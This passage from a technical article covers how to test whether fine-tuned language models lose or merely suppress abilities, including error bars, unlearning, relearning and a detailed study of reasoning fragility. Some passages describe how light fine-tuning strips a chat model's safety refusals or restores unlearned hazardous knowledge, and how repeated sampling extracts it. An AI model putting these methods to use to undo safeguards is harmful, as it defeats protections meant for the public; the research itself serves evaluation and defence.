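A common mistake is to run the same test several times and report the spread as the error bar. Wang gives the example of two models that always repeat their answers and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated runs would show no spread, but with another 100 questions each score could easily shift by five. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs and warns readers not to use them to judge whether two models differ. The 2025 preprint by Harmon and colleagues reports the same kind of spread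 for its forgetting figures. The 8.2% for Qwen2.5 Instruct, for example, has a margin of 0.3, which doesn't account for the choice of questions. The choice of questions stops mattering only when the claim is about those exact questions, as with a published driving-theory test.

A test score needs a wider confidence interval when the questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller treated each passage as a unit, the standard error was three times as large.

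Scoring with another AI model adds more noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. Part of this error should cancel if the same judge, given the same instructions, scores the model before and after training. Kaplan makes a similar argument, except that a judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

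### Repeating the training

Repeating the later training stage with a different random seed produces a different model, as the repeated attacks on RepNoise and TAR showed. Giving one model a longer test or sampling its answers repeatedly would not measure this variation. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

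*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much scores vary between training runs by repeating one recipe with different seeds, a fixed benchmark and no randomness in the answers. The variation was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. The study's earlier comparisons had relied on the assumption that a second run would give the same score.

Variation between training runs isn't always large. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five fine-tuning runs on different samples from the same pool of documents gave very similar results, even though each test used only about 200 to 245 responses. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another. A tester therefore has to measure the variation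 for their particular training recipe and test.

More test items can't average this noise away, because one seed can affect many items at once. Suppose the chemistry model's loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\tau = 2$ points. With $R$ runs, the standard error of the average loss is approximately

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{R}}$$

With one run on 1,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.4$ points, where 1.26 comes from the sampling of items and 2 from variation between runs. Using 10,000 items reduces it only to about 2.0, while five runs on the original 1,000 items reduce it to about 1.5. The number of runs and items needed also depends on how large a loss the developer is willing to accept.

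Extra training runs are needed to support a claim about a training method, such as "this fine-tuning stage lowers chemistry scores by two points". Someone deciding whether to release one finished model doesn't need them, because the interval over test items already describes that model. Harmon and colleagues tested released models, usually with only one training run for each, so their figures describe those models better than the methods that produced them.

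Repeated runs can also show which losses are systematic. If the chemistry model loses the same 40 questions in all five runs, the later stage probably damages something those questions have in common, and the developer can look for it. If each run loses a different 90, the stage is still doing damage, but the questions lost in one run won't predict those lost in the next.

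## Telling an erased ability from a suppressed one

Even if the chemistry model loses the same 40 questions in every run, the count doesn't show why. The later training may have erased the ability, so the weights no longer contain what the model needs to answer. It may have suppressed the ability, so the model doesn't use it when asked, though it is still in the weights. Or the model may answer as well as before, but in a form that the scoring program can't read.

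If a model seems to have lost an ability because the test scored its answers wrongly, the developer only has to fix the scoring program. A short round of training can restore a suppressed ability, but the developer has to teach an erased one again. Easy restoration is a problem when the ability is dangerous. If safety training only suppressed a model's knowledge of weapons, someone with the weights may be able to restore it with little training, or a later developer may do so by accident.

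Researchers define erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out of the unchanged model, even when light fine-tuning recovers some of it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which knowledge is gone only if the weights contain no information about it. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ must be zero, where $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after an attempt to remove that answer. The stricter standard suits questions about durability, because someone will probably train the model again.

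### Answer extraction and format

The easiest check is to read some of the failed answers and rescore them with a program that accepts more answer formats. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, repairing the format of the answers raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 without changing the model.

It also helps to split a score into how often the model uses the expected format and how accurate it is when it does. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, did this for a multilingual model before and after RL, using MATH, a set of 5,000 problems. The score rose by 34.8 points. The share of responses with the final answer in a box, as the benchmark expects, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The change in boxing accounted for 95.2% of the gain. A later stage that made the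 model stop boxing its answers could cause an equally large fall. But the split doesn't prove that the unboxed answers were right, because the model may have left out the box mostly on problems it couldn't solve. Only regrading those answers would settle this, which Raj and colleagues had not done.

The question's format can also cause a false loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed to have lost common sense, with scores down 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions but requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only prompt didn't work for logic questions, on which even the original model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A new format is therefore useful only if the original model can show its ability in it.

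Format may also explain only part of a loss. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores by 3.1 points when every model had to use the same format, and by 1.6 points when each model used the format that suited it best.

### A different prompt or a forced opening

If the answers are readable but wrong, the tester can try a different prompt. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan gave an early reason to do this in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They argue that a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning can bias this inference towards the new task while the old ability survives. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that changing the prompt can restore a lost capability.

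The tester can also write the first words of the response and let the model continue. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that, in models without post-training, 97% of responses that began with "Okay" contained phrases about checking the work, compared with 5% of those that began with "To". One response in this self-checking style never calculated the answer, so the tester should score the answers rather than the appearance of reasoning.

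*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied models that stop writing out their reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights on chemistry answers that had no separate reasoning section. They measured how often each model still wrote a complete reasoning section, and how accurate its answers were when it did. In several settings, complete reasoning sections became much rarer, but the answers that had them stayed accurate. This suggests that the models could still reason but did so less often. As with the boxed answers, the questions that still got complete reasoning may have been the easier ones. Forcing the model to begin reasoning on every question avoids this bias.

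If a new prompt restores the score, the ability was probably still there, unless the prompt supplied it, as solved examples might. One can check for this by giving the same prompt to a model that never had the ability. If no prompt works, the ability may still be there. Sheikh's models recovered their suppressed reasoning in five training updates, after prompting at test time had recovered less than half of it.

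### Many answers to the same question

A model may still give the right answer occasionally, even if its most likely answer is wrong. If each sampled answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 2\%$, a single attempt will almost always fail, but 100 attempts will succeed at least once 87% of the time. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises tests of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, because most of them check only the model's most likely answer. Once sampling produces the first token of a sensitive answer, the model can assign much higher probability to the rest.

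Sampling more answers also makes a lucky guess more likely. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. The test therefore needs open-ended questions and a control model that never had the knowledge. A model that answers correctly once in 100 attempts is of little use to a customer, but it may be enough for an attacker who can recognise the correct answer.

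### Brief retraining and a control

The last check is to train the model a little on the lost ability and see how quickly it returns. However, this training could teach the ability anew. Raj and colleagues, for example, restored most of a model's lost skill at finding answers in Indic-language passages by training it to imitate an earlier checkpoint. The recovery doesn't show that the skill had survived, because the earlier checkpoint could have supplied it.

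Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, dealt with this by also retraining a control. They had first studied small models trained to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this to an existing ability a *wrapper*. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored much of their original ability to count *a*.

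They then used small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned some to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, according to an automated classifier, for the control and two of the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
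|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on filtered stories | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered and randomised stories | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The model in the middle row started level with the control but recovered much faster, which suggests it had kept some of the ability. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a tester who looked only then could not have told whether the model was recovering the ability or learning it from scratch. Slow recovery is ambiguous too, because rescaling a model's weights can slow later training without removing the ability.

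*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining produces a new model instead of probing the original. This objection matters for claims about what users can get from the current model, but less for claims about durability, because the next developer to train the model will produce a new one anyway.

### Spurious forgetting

A cleaner way to avoid reteaching isolated facts is to retrain the model on some of them and test it on others. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

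Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model from each checkpoint on the questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so this retraining couldn't teach the answers about the other half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% at the end of the new training. They call this *spurious forgetting*, meaning that the knowledge survives but the model no longer applies it to the task.

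They also report that training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Training it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because the same ten passes might also teach a model without safety training to refuse.

Suppression and erasure can happen together. Palit and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's list. The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

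To find out why, they split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to each old question $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change across questions of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is what remains of the change for an individual question. The average change favoured answers from the new people's list, and this hid the facts about A. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from the changes specific to each fact. Continued training also undid much of the average change once the model had learned the new facts.

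OLMo 2 1B, a public model that had learned real facts, regained them during training on invented people but not during training on real products and their manufacturers. After the product training, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. A score that stays low throughout further training can therefore still be due mostly to suppression.

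### Relearning after unlearning

The same method can test whether unlearning worked. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a small model unlearn facts about ten fictitious authors, then retrained it on some of those facts, leaving out every item that named a chosen book by each author. When the unlearning had been light, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but deeper unlearning made recovery harder. In another experiment, retraining on Harry Potter text without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" led the model to produce her name again. They also found that retraining on general public information restored hazardous knowledge in a similar way.

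Unlearned facts were more likely to return if the model had linked them more strongly. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise lists of names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it for 17 steps on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

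Deeb and Roger made the test more systematic. They divided sets of largely independent facts into five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, they used random birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

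Birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. With two of the unlearning methods, the model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy, where guessing alone would give at least 25%. The facts may have been erased, but failure to recover them doesn't prove it. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

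Deeb and Roger therefore checked that their method could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed that knowledge by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The method works only with facts where learning some doesn't help the model guess the others, so it can't test a skill such as coding. The main safeguard when testing a skill is a control model that never had it.

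Whether an ability looks erased or suppressed also depends on the retraining data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned the names of fictitious authors and compared two ways of bringing them back. Retraining on questions with the same sentence form that asked for other authors' names worked better than retraining on questions about the same authors' birthplaces and occupations. Researchers using an earlier benchmark had concluded that a related topic mattered most, but they trained for one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of updates and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of a related topic disappeared. The best of many scores can be high partly by chance, so the control needs to be scored the same way.

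### Leaked test answers that return

A score inflated by leaked test questions can also seem to fade and then return. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP. The control version's data had no leaked copies. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but by the end of pretraining their advantage over the controls was close to zero.

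The researchers then trained both versions with either SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' training questions, which did not include the leaked items. GRPO is a form of RL that compares several responses to the same question. The contaminated models regained their lead, by more than 2 points in all but one comparison and by up to 4 points. After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which test similar abilities with unleaked questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that RL turned some of the leaked material into a more general ability. They also suspect that the leaked copies helped because their prompts exactly matched the test's.

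These gaps are small given the size of the tests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at an accuracy of 50% the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.8 points either way, without counting variation between training runs. The return of the leaked answers is still fairly credible, because the gap reopened in several models and on both benchmarks. The contrast between SFT and RL is less certain, because it depends on differences between gaps that are only a few points wide.

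## A durability test worked through: reasoning learned from repeated solutions

Developers often teach a model to reason by training it many times on a small set of worked solutions. In September 2026, Sheikh published a study of whether this makes the reasoning more fragile. Its design is a useful example for other testers because it combines an untrained control, several later training stages, repeated training runs and brief retraining.

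### Why developers repeat solutions

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Good examples of this working take a lot of effort to produce, because a person or a stronger model has to write them and someone has to check them. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 questions with solutions, and *LIMO* (2025) used 817. The s1 recipe trains on its full set five times and the LIMO recipe 15 times. LIMO is based on the idea that pretraining has already given the model the knowledge it needs, so a few good examples are enough to get it to reason.

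Repeating the same solutions in training looks like a good choice at handoff. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model the same number of updates on different amounts of data. Training on 400 solutions 128 times beat training on 51,200 solutions once by 12 to 26 percentage points on hard mathematics and science tests. Part of the benefit was that the models learned to finish their responses. They finished only 24% after a single pass through the data, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU to check whether the training had damaged older knowledge, but they didn't train the models again to see whether the new reasoning would last.

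### Three models trained on the same kind of solution

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model with 9 billion weights and no post-training. The main test was 221 medium and hard problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, with four sampled answers to each. The base model already solved 94.7% of the problems when it reasoned before answering.

For training data, Sheikh had the base model solve other problems and kept its correct solutions. Training a model on its own correct solutions teaches it no new mathematics, so differences between the trained models should come from how the training presented the texts. Sheikh trained a LoRA adapter for each model with the same learning rate and 140 updates of 32 examples (4,480 examples in all).

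| Model | Problems | Different solutions | Visits to each problem | Passes through each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 579 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 4,480 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | 4,474 | 7.7 | 1 |

Unlike the once-trained model, the drilled model is trained on the same texts repeatedly, and on far fewer problems. If it turned out to be fragile, either difference could be the reason. The fresh-solution model is trained on the same problems as the drilled model, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution almost every time. If a shortage of problems caused the fragility, the fresh-solution model would be fragile too.

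Even this comparison can't fully separate repetition from a lack of variety, because a model that repeats texts for a fixed number of updates sees fewer different texts. After 20 updates, an earlier copy of the drilled model had seen its 579 solutions about once each, and it later held up about as well as the once-trained model. A small number of texts is therefore not enough to cause the problem, although that copy had also had much less training.

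### Forced and free accuracy

Sheikh scored every model in two ways. For *free accuracy*, the model generates the whole response itself. For *forced accuracy*, the tester starts the response with the marker that opens the reasoning block, where the model writes its working, and the model continues from there.

The base model's free accuracy was 74.7%, because it opened a reasoning block in only 39% of its answers. The drilled and once-trained models always opened one, and their free accuracy rose to 95.2% and 94.1%. Their forced accuracy, 95.4% and 94.6%, was almost the same as the base model's. Training made the model reason more often but hardly changed the quality of its reasoning.

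### Equal at handoff, unequal after instruction tuning

The most realistic later stage, the *one-epoch stage*, was one pass through 8,544 instructions with human-written responses. It took 267 updates at the learning rate used for the reasoning training. Sheikh also ran two stress tests of 20 updates each at three times that learning rate. The instruction stress test used 640 of the same instructions. The answer-only stress test used programming puzzles with bare answers, which reward a model for skipping the reasoning. Training continued on the three trained models' existing adapters, while the base model started with a new one.

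The table gives forced accuracy in percent.

| Model | Handoff | One-epoch stage | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |

To compare two models, Sheikh calculates the *extra loss*, which is how much more one model lost than the other. If $h$ is a model's accuracy at handoff and $e$ its accuracy after the later stage, the extra loss of model $X$ over model $Y$ is

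$$(h_X - e_X) - (h_Y - e_Y)$$

In the one-epoch stage, the drilled model's extra loss over the once-trained model was

$$(95.4 - 86.0) - (94.6 - 94.8) = 9.4 + 0.2 = 9.6 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting the second model's loss removes the damage that the stage does to both models, and measuring each model from its own handoff score removes any difference in their starting scores. The 95% interval is 6.9 to 12.4 points, and it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems.

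The gap widened in the stress tests, where the drilled model lost 36.2 points more than the once-trained model after the harsher instruction training and 73.1 more after the puzzles. Compared with the fresh-solution model, it lost 36.4 and 72.5 points more. Before running the experiment, Sheikh decided that a gap of at least 20 points in both tests would count as evidence that repeated texts were the cause. The fresh-solution model, trained on the same 579 problems, stayed within a point of the once-trained model in all three stages.

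The drilled model also lost accuracy on harder problems after the instruction stress test. On 59 questions from the AIME mathematics competition, its forced accuracy fell from 69.9% to 22.0%, while the once-trained model's went from 69.5% to 70.8%.

Measuring only free accuracy would have missed most of this difference. After the instruction stress test, none of the models opened a reasoning block on its own, and their free accuracy fell to between 22% and 34%. The drilled and once-trained models were only 9.7 points apart on free accuracy but 35.4 points apart on forced accuracy. Twist and colleagues saw a similar pattern after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on chemistry. The model solved 80% of a set of GSM8K problems, but 98% of those on which it still wrote complete reasoning.

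Forced accuracy, in contrast, can miss losses that users would notice. By that measure, the once-trained model lost nothing in the instruction stress test, but its accuracy on questions asked in the ordinary way fell by about 60 points. Free accuracy describes what users get, while forced accuracy is better for testing whether the model can still reason. Twist and colleagues reduced the decline in voluntary reasoning in three of their four models with a small change to the later training. They left the empty reasoning section out of the loss calculation, so the models no longer learned to leave it empty.

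### What the drilled model had lost

A model may stop reasoning early even after the reasoning block is opened. After the answer-only stress test, about half of the drilled model's forced responses stopped within 100 tokens, and only 8 of 884 closed the block. Some responses gave the correct final number but didn't put it in the box that the scoring program expected. Counting those as correct raised the drilled model's score by just under 10 points, but the extra loss was still 64.0 points.

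If the model had only picked up a habit of stopping early, making it continue should have restored its accuracy. Sheikh tried this in two ways. The first, from Muennighoff and colleagues, adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop thinking. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stress test and 6.5% after the answer-only test. The second kept the model from ending its turn before it closed the reasoning block. This recovered 43% of the model's loss after the first test and none after the second. After the second test, the model typically wrote one boxed answer after another until it ran out of space.

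By a rule that Sheikh had set in advance, the "Wait" result meant that the model had lost the ability to reason. Brief retraining then showed that this conclusion was wrong. Sheikh trained the damaged models on the base model's correct solutions to new problems and tested them after 1, 2, 5 and 20 updates. The share of the gap that $k$ updates close is

$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}$$

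where $a_0$ is the damaged model's accuracy, $a_k$ its accuracy after $k$ updates, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same stress test. After the instruction stress test, one update raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five raised it to 93.9%. That gives $R_5 = (93.9 - 59.3)/(94.7 - 59.3) \approx 0.98$. After the answer-only test, five updates took it from 22.5% to 92.8%.

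The five updates used 160 worked solutions, which might have taught the model some mathematics. As a control, Sheikh gave the once-trained model the same training, and its score changed by at most 0.6 points. This control is weak because the once-trained model was already near the highest score it could get. A better control used training data that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, such as reasoned replies to everyday requests. Twenty updates on this data brought the drilled model back to 94.0% and 92.3%. The later stage had therefore suppressed the reasoning without erasing it, as with the abilities that other researchers recovered with a little retraining.

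### Continuing the old adapter or starting a new one

All the losses so far come from models whose old adapter was trained further. A developer who runs several training stages in one adapter trains this way, but people who download merged weights can't.

Sheikh merged each adapter into the base weights and repeated the later stages. The work had moved to different software, so Sheikh first checked that the merged models still behaved like the originals. The drilled model scored 95.7% at handoff in the new software, compared with 95.4% before, and Sheikh measured all later losses from the new figure.

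| Later stage | Extra loss, old adapter continued | Extra loss, new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch, constant learning rate | 9.6 | −0.2 |
| One epoch, standard schedule | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| Instruction stress test | 36.2 | 9.4 |

The standard schedule raises the learning rate gradually at the start, lowers it towards the end and limits very large gradients. These precautions didn't protect the drilled model when training continued on its old adapter. In the one-epoch stage, a new adapter protected it with or without the precautions. Sheikh had wrongly predicted an extra loss of at least 5 points in that case. Training all the merged weights for one epoch was also fairly safe, with an extra loss of 1.5 points and an interval that included zero.

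The change of software could have explained the protection, so Sheikh also continued training the old adapter in the new software. The drilled model lost 6.7 points in that run, which suggests that the protection came from the new adapter.

Merging doesn't make the drilled model as durable as the others. In a single run of the instruction stress test with a new adapter, it lost 9.3 points, while the once-trained and fresh-solution models lost nothing. The harsher tests on merged weights are weak evidence about the effect of repetition, because the two models trained without it had very different results.

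Other work also gives reason to be careful with a long-lived adapter. *Merge before Forget* (2025) compares ways of training a model on a series of tasks and reports that simply continuing one adapter from task to task did worst among the LoRA methods. But a fresh start is not always better, because in the paper's proposed merging method, starting each task from the last fine-tuned adapter worked better than starting from zero.

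### Larger adapter factors make larger updates

Sheikh's explanation for the difference starts from the way an adapter stores its changes. It adds a product $UV$ of two matrices to each weight matrix, and one update changes this product by

$$(U + \Delta U)(V + \Delta V) - UV = U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V + \Delta U\,\Delta V$$

The last term is small. Each of the other two multiplies the change in one factor by the other factor. As in the lopsided two-weight network, larger factors therefore make each update move the model's weights further, even with the Adam optimiser.

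Drilling had enlarged the factors. The norm of the $U$ matrices, a measure of their overall size, was 27.8 in the drilled adapter and 14.2 in the once-trained one. Before measuring the effect, Sheikh predicted that five updates of the instruction stress test would move the drilled model's weights at least twice as far as the once-trained model's. They moved 2.4 times as far, by 0.80% of the weights' norm compared with 0.33%. Much of the difference was in the output head, the layer that produces scores for the next token. Excluding that layer, the ratio was 1.7.

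A new adapter begins with $U = 0$ in every model, so its updates should be about the same size in all of them. Sheikh found that these updates moved the drilled weights at most 1.05 times as far as the once-trained weights. It is less clear why repetition enlarges $U$, but Sheikh guesses that the same texts produce the same gradients on every pass, so the changes add up, whereas gradients from different texts partly cancel out.

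The explanation fits these measurements but does not account for some results. At the ordinary learning rate, the drilled model's extra loss stayed at about 10 to 13 points from 20 updates to a full epoch, although its weights kept moving. In the stress test with a new adapter, the drilled model lost more than the once-trained model even though its weights moved no further. Repetition must therefore have left some weakness in the merged weights, which continued training of the old adapter makes worse. A more direct test would be to lower the drilled model's learning rate until its weights moved only as far as the once-trained model's, and check whether the extra loss disappeared.

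*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for simple linear classifiers: a larger adapter, relative to the original weights, causes more forgetting of the pretraining data. The theorem does not cover whether what the model learned through the adapter survives further training.

### Output shift and weight change

Accuracy at handoff gave no hint that the drilled model was fragile, so Sheikh looked for other measurements that would. One is how far training had shifted the model's outputs. Take solutions that the base model wrote, with $n$ tokens in all. Let $p(y_t)$ and $q(y_t)$ be the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to token $y_t$, given the text before it. The output shift is

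$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)}$$

The average fall in the log-probability of the base model's own tokens was 0.111 for the drilled model, a drop of about 10% in the probability of a typical token, and 0.0004 for the once-trained model. Most of the shift came from *over-sharpening*, meaning that where the drilled model still preferred the same token as the base model, it had become even more confident in that token.

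To test whether over-sharpening caused the fragility, Sheikh induced over-sharpening without repetition by training another model once on each of about 4,450 solutions. The base model had written these at a low sampling temperature, which keeps it closer to its most likely tokens. The new model's output shift was 0.082, about three-quarters of the drilled model's. But in both stress tests its loss was within two points of the once-trained model's, so a large output shift does not always indicate fragility.

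A fragile model can also have a small output shift. In a separate arithmetic experiment, Sheikh mixed the starting model's own responses into the drilling, which reduced the output shift from 0.139 to 0.0085. That model still lost 27.1 points in the answer-only test, while comparable models without repetition lost at most 4.2.

The second measure is the size of the adapter's total change to the weights, relative to the weights themselves:

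$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

In the 9-billion-weight models trained for about eight passes over the solutions, the weights changed by 2.0% to 2.8%, and scores on the instruction stress test fell by between 12 and 62 points. In models trained for at most about three passes, the weights changed by no more than 1.2%, and scores fell by at most 1.7 points. Sheikh noticed this split only after the experiments, then tested it by predicting that five passes would change a model's weights by about 1.4%. The weights changed by 1.35%, and the model's score fell by 9.5 points.

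Weight change doesn't predict how much a drilled model will lose. One model whose weights changed by 2.50% lost 12.4 points, while another whose weights changed by 2.22% lost 62.1. In Sheikh's experiments, weight change also added little information beyond the number of passes.

### Replay and fresh solutions

Sheikh tested replay by replacing two of the 32 examples in each batch with the drilled model's original solutions. In a gentler instruction stage, with 60 updates at the ordinary learning rate, replay reduced the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. The interval for the 1.1-point loss included zero.

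Replay gave less protection in the stress tests. With replay, the drilled model finished the instruction test at 91.5% instead of 59.3%, and the answer-only test at 55.8% instead of 22.5%. Replay therefore cut its losses by 89% and 46%. Sheikh had predicted a cut of at least half in both tests, so the prediction narrowly failed on the answer-only test.

The developer can avoid the issue earlier by training on a new solution each time a problem repeats, as with the fresh-solution model. This requires up to eight correct solutions per problem instead of one, but no extra problems. When the model can already solve most of the problems, it can write the extra solutions itself.

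### Other runs, models and tasks

The first results came from one set of drilled problems and one training run. Sheikh then repeated the experiment with a second set of problems, in two entirely new runs, with solutions written by the stronger model gpt-oss-120b, and on two other models. The table shows how many more points the drilled model lost than the once-trained model.

| Experiment | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
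|---|---|---|
| First run | 36.2 | 73.1 |
| First run, second set of drilled problems | 12.6 | 88.6 |
| Second run | 61.1 | not run |
| Third run | 48.9 | not run |
| Solutions from gpt-oss-120b | 59.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights | 38.3 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.2 | 40.0 |

The drilled model lost more every time. In the instruction stress test, the extra loss varied almost fivefold, from 12.6 to 61.1 points, even though the base model and training recipe were the same. Sheikh therefore makes a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. The extra loss was steadier in the gentler instruction stage, at 13.1, 13.1 and 17.8 points in the three runs.

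The first two rows are also evidence against using a single stress test to rank fragile models. The drilled model trained on the second set of problems was the more durable of the two in the instruction test but the less durable in the answer-only test.

In the instruction stress test, the drilled version of the 35-billion-weight model fell from 94.9% to 50.8%, but the untrained base model fell further, from 96.0% to 48.1%. The once-trained version fell only to 91.0%. The drilled version lost 38.3 points more than the once-trained version, which could mean that training once on each solution protected the model and drilling did not. The answer-only test is clearer evidence of harm from repetition, because there the base model lost only 2.3 points and the drilled model lost 73.4.

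Models also differ in how many passes they can tolerate. After about three passes, the 9-billion-weight model lost little in either stress test, while the 35-billion-weight model lost 16.6 points in the answer-only test and Nemotron lost 25.8 in the instruction test. A limit found on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the limit for another.

The pattern also appeared in a number puzzle, where a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression. Models trained repeatedly on the same attempts from a teacher model lost almost 70 points in the answer-only test. The teacher, its starting model and a copy that had trained about once on each attempt lost at most 4.2 points.

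The base model could already do much of what each of these tasks required. Sheikh also tried a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved only 0.2% of these problems.

| Model | Handoff | After the gentler stage | Loss in points | Share of the skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9 | 26.6 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Once-trained | 66.3 | 50.8 | 15.5 | 23% |
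| Fresh-solution | 58.1 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 33% |

The main harm from repetition here was that the model learned less, which an ordinary held-out test would have shown. All three models then lost part of the new skill. The model trained on repeated solutions lost the fewest points, but it lost a larger share of its skill than the model that saw each solution once. A difference in points lost is easy to interpret only when the models start at the same level, as they did in mathematics. After the instruction stress test, all three scored below half a percent.

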